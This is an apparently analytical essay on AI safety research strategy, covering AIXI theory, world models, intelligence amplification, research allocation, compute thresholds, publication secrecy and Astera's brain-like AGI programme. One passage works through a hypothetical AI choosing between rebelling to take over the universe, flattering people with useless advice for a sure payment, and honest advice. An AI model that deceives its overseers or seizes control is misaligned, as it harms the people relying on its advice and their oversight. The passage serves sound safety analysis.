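Wyeth and Ruthenis both work on theory meant to apply to many kinds of AI. Wyeth's new organisation, AIXI Labs, studies AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

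*Announcing AIXI Labs* (July 2026) defends starting from a model as unrealistic as AIXI. It argues that deep learning works by finding shortcuts through problems that are intractable in the worst case, so a safety theory that covered only efficient algorithms with proven guarantees would practically require replacing deep learning. It also claims that today's AIs resemble AIXI more than they resemble textbook reinforcement learning.

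Wyeth no longer endorses his earlier essay on the limits of scaling language models, but he still studies ideal agents. General theory is thus a fairly safe choice for people who may change their minds about the route to AGI. But his shorter timelines have changed how he works. Since mid-2025, he has posted most of his safety work quickly and unpolished, long before formal publication. After losing his bet, he also began to favour research that could produce results sooner and career choices that would give him more near-term influence. The main doubt about general theory is whether anyone can connect it to real systems, and critics complain that it has produced few testable predictions.

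Ruthenis set himself a rough deadline of 2030 for solving alignment. His *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes building a standalone model of the world, an approach he says is meant for the case where alignment is "punishingly hard" and people get only one attempt. Because the model would have no goals of its own, it might avoid the problem of giving an AGI the right desires. But Byrnes's brain-like AGI would also contain a model of the world, so Ruthenis's success could give someone else much of what they needed to build one.

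Some safety proposals depend on how an agent weighs risks, regardless of how it is built. A commenter on Byrnes's July notes recommended William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley's idea of making AIs risk-averse, so that they prefer a modest, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. In one of their examples, risk aversion reduces the payment needed for an AI to cooperate from 2% of the universe to $1.99.

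Byrnes replied with a case in which people pay an AI $500 for advice on stopping a hostile superintelligence. If the AI gives advice that sounds good but is useless, it gets the money, but the superintelligence later destroys the AI. If it gives honest advice, people may reject the advice, in which case the AI gets nothing and is destroyed. If it rebels, it has a 50% chance of ruling the universe and otherwise gets nothing.

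Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI values ruling the universe at 1, being paid and surviving at 0.95, and being paid and then destroyed at 0.9. Rebellion is worth 0.5 to it, and useless advice is worth 0.9. Honest advice is worth 0.95 times the chance that people accept it, so the AI will be honest only if that chance is above about 95%. The same preference for a sure payment that stops it from rebelling also gives it a reason to flatter people.

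The commenter suggested paying AIs only after the danger had passed. Useless advice would then earn nothing, and the AI would do better by being honest than by rebelling whenever the chance of acceptance was above about 53%. This is an improvement, but it works only if the AI trusts people to pay and people can give it these preferences.

### Making people more intelligent

Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is too hard for people as they are. He co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes reprogenetics, the use of genetic and reproductive technology to let parents choose their children's genes. He hopes some of these children will grow up to be intelligent enough to solve alignment or find another way to avoid extinction.

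In his 2026 *FAQ* on the subject, he asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the 3rd on making people more intelligent. He argues that if people each choose the most important cause, almost nobody will work on other important ones.

The usual objection is that AGI will come first. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* pointed out that a child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen accepts that reprogenetics will be almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but thinks people shouldn't be confident that it will. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and that it kills everyone unless the world has been made safe first. Making the world safe in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about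 5 percentage points. With a 10% chance each year, it would still reduce the risk by about 1 percentage point.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the project speeding up the world's rescue by ten years and on the rescue working. The law is one obstacle. Mother Jones (2026) reports that every developed country prohibits or heavily restricts editing embryos.

A deeper problem is that smarter people might also build AGI sooner. Benson-Tilsen discusses this in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He believes they would do more good than harm, but he also believes that progress towards AGI depends on a few very original thinkers, and his project would create more of them. The project reduces the risk only if these people help alignment more than they help AGI, or if they are more cautious than today's researchers. Constantin has met insightful people who want to build superintelligence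 anyway, which gives some reason to doubt that they would be more cautious.

### How to divide the effort

Byrnes gives two answers when people ask why he doesn't work on language models. The diplomatic one, as he calls it, is that nobody knows what AGI will look like, so researchers should prepare for several possibilities, and few are preparing for the one he works on. The undiplomatic one is that he doesn't think language models will reach AGI. Only the first answer gives someone who disagrees with him about language models a reason to want more work like his.

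A simple calculation can test that first answer. Suppose a new paradigm has only a 20% chance of being the route to AGI, and that 5 out of every 100 safety researchers work on it while the other 95 work on language models. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount of progress. One more person in a group of *n* then adds about 1/*n* as much as the first. If both kinds of work are equally tractable, the value of one more researcher on the new paradigm, compared with one more on language models, is

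(0.20 / 5) ÷ (0.80 / 95) ≈ 4.8

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| Assumption | Relative value of one more researcher on the new paradigm |
|---|---|
| As above | 4.8 |
| 10 of the 100 already work on it | 2.3 |
| 20 of the 100 already work on it | 1 |
| Work on it is a fifth as productive | 0.95 |
| A tenth of the work on language models also helps with it | 1.4 |
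| It has an 80% chance of being the route | 76 |

The fourth row is a serious possibility. Researchers can already experiment on language models, but not on a brain-like AGI. Work on brain-like AGI might be wasted even if language models fail to reach AGI, because their successor might not resemble a brain. Someone who thinks this work is a third as productive as work on language models should want about 8% of researchers to do it, which is not far from the present 5%.

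The row about shared benefits may matter even more. If language models reach AGI first and researchers have made them trustworthy, they could help people deal with whatever comes next. If researchers have failed, there may be nobody left to benefit from work on a new paradigm. So safety work on language models matters even to people who expect another kind of AI to follow them. The advantage in the first row disappears once about 16% of that work carries over.

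LLM-focused researchers could add that future models will do the theory faster, so people needn't do it now. This objection is weakest if AGI needs a new paradigm, which is the case the theory is meant for. Language models would then probably lack something important, perhaps the ability to come up with the new ideas that alignment needs.

The example therefore supports moderately more work on other kinds of AI, but not a mass move away from language models. Reward design, secure testing and methods for testing an AI that keeps learning are the best places to start, because they would be useful for both language models and other kinds of AI.

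Some researchers also plan for AI that falls between today's language models and brain-like AGI. *My research agenda and work*, apparently by Byrnes's colleague Seth Herd, predicts that developers will add continual learning and better control of long tasks to language models, and explores how to align the resulting systems. Herd considers this the most likely route to an AI that could take over, but accepts that something like Byrnes's brain-like AGI could overtake it.

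### Pauses and limits on computing power

Byrnes wants AGI to come later, but he has doubts about most attempts to delay it. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he argued that the 2023 proposal to pause the largest training runs would probably be good if scaled-up language models were the route to AGI, but probably counterproductive if AGI needed something very different. He expected that companies unable to do bigger runs would put more effort into finding better methods, which a new paradigm needs.

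Byrnes's worry is untested, because the pause never happened. A pause could also have slowed research. Many improvements to language models show their value only in large experiments, which a limit on computing power would prevent, and a pause might have driven away the investors who pay researchers' salaries. His worry applies mainly to people who could discover a new method on a few chips and would be looking for one anyway.

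By 2025 Byrnes's main objection was that rules for large data centres would miss AI that needs little computation. This objection depends heavily on his estimate of the computation needed. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Byrnes expects human-level AI to need about 2×10^22, which is 500 times less.

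The critic who expects a gradual takeoff suggested that an early version might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime. That would be about 3×10^26 operations, or 30 times the threshold. If so, regulators would see the first such system, but they might not have long to act. If its efficiency improved as fast as MIRI estimates for language models, later versions would fall below the threshold in about a year.

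Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor a huge number of ordinary computers. They could instead ban AI with certain abilities, however it works. Such a ban would legally cover a new paradigm, but officials would still have to find the people building it. Byrnes thinks regulation of researchers who test small models and publish the results is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He mentions that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional.

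Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful and calls a pause or ban a top priority, though he doubts that it could stop every kind of AGI research. In Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), he argues for stigmatising AGI development the way people stigmatise experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Stigma could deter a researcher with ten chips whom no inspector would find, but it would work less well on people who think they are making AI safer. He also argues that a pause is useful only if people use it to work on a lasting solution, and compares a pause without one to bailing out a boat and never patching the hull.

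Byrnes doesn't oppose all such measures. In July 2026 he wrote that a successful pause would be great, but that he didn't expect one. He also supports smaller steps, such as a public assurance from governments that AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.

Policy researchers have begun to look beyond language models. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, calls them "never the whole of AI, only its first commercial frontier". Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* recommends a broader policy agenda for AI that predicts how its surroundings will change. Its concerns include privacy, faulty simulations, legal liability and military use. Rules that addressed all of these could still allow people to develop and publish the learning method that Byrnes fears.

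### What to publish

To slow the search for a new paradigm, Byrnes asks researchers not to publish ideas that could lead to AGI. He also asks their managers not to base pay, hiring and promotion on open publications, and points out that companies in most other industries, such as SpaceX, publish far less. He expects this to gain little time but has no better idea.

He follows his own advice and keeps to himself much of what he thinks language models lack. But if those ideas are wrong, publishing them would let other people find the mistake, and he might then work on something more useful. Ruthenis went further in the title of a 2023 post, where he told people not to share information that would be dangerous if someone else's view of AI risk were correct. Nearly every advance is dangerous on somebody's view, so following this rule strictly would stop most AI research from being published.

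Secrecy also achieves less when other people share their work openly. According to Byrnes, nearly everyone working towards brain-like AGI, including LeCun, Sutton, Hawkins and most academics, is committed to publishing ideas and code promptly. They also discuss in public what today's AI is missing. The Astera Institute's research page, *Neuro-AI*, lists learning continually from experience, planning, and building layered models of the world among the problems the institute wants to solve.

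Sceptics could therefore probably say what they think language models lack without revealing much, as long as they didn't explain how to supply it. Byrnes moved in this direction in 2026 with his posts on imitation and continual learning. To keep the rest private, a sceptic could write down the argument and its predictions, then publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the document. If the predictions came true, the sceptic could reveal the document and prove that nobody had changed it. Critics couldn't check the reasoning until then, but they could judge the sceptic's record afterwards.

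Secrecy is less of a problem for most of Byrnes's alignment research, because he thinks rewards explain little of what an AI can do. If so, a paper on the origins of human kindness is much safer to publish than one on how the cortex learns.

### Safety as a selling point

Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models will help researchers trying to replace them with rival methods, because those researchers can tell campaigners that they are on the same side. He says almost everyone he can think of who does this kind of research describes it in words that suggest safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He thinks they are generally sincere but mistaken.

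His own employer, the Astera Institute, is an example. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, its co-founder McCaleb (2026) announced that the institute would put more than $1 billion into brain-inspired AGI over the following decade. He says it will speed up the development of "safe, efficient and aligned AGI". He argues that nobody has solved the alignment of today's models, and that learning from the brain could lead to systems that are "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive".

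The argument is incomplete because an AI could think like a person and still not care about people. It would be much stronger if the project were also working out which rewards make people kind. Astera gives six examples of problems its AI team studies. One is how an agent can tell which of its actions earned a reward, but none is about what the rewards should be. Byrnes complains about the same imbalance in the rest of the field.

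The institute's publication policy also seems to have changed. An older page, Astera's *AGI Program*, promised to consider safety carefully before releasing code or results. McCaleb's announcement commits the work to open science and says that sharing insights serves progress on AGI better than "locking insights away". Someone could hold both positions, but the newer one is close to the opposite of what Byrnes asks researchers to do.

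Byrnes is a research fellow at Astera, which has funded him since August 2022. He writes that it has "a few safety-focused staff including me", and that his colleagues who are trying to build brain-like AGI don't all share his view of the extinction risk. He had publicly criticised George's views on safety before George joined. He also names Astera among the organisations founded in the hope of building AGI more safely than others would, and thinks the growing number of such projects has only made things worse.

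He has an obvious conflict of interest, and his presence may make the project look safer than it is. But he criticises his employer openly, and if his colleagues succeed, they will need to choose a reward function. He has a better chance of influencing that choice from inside the institute than from outside.
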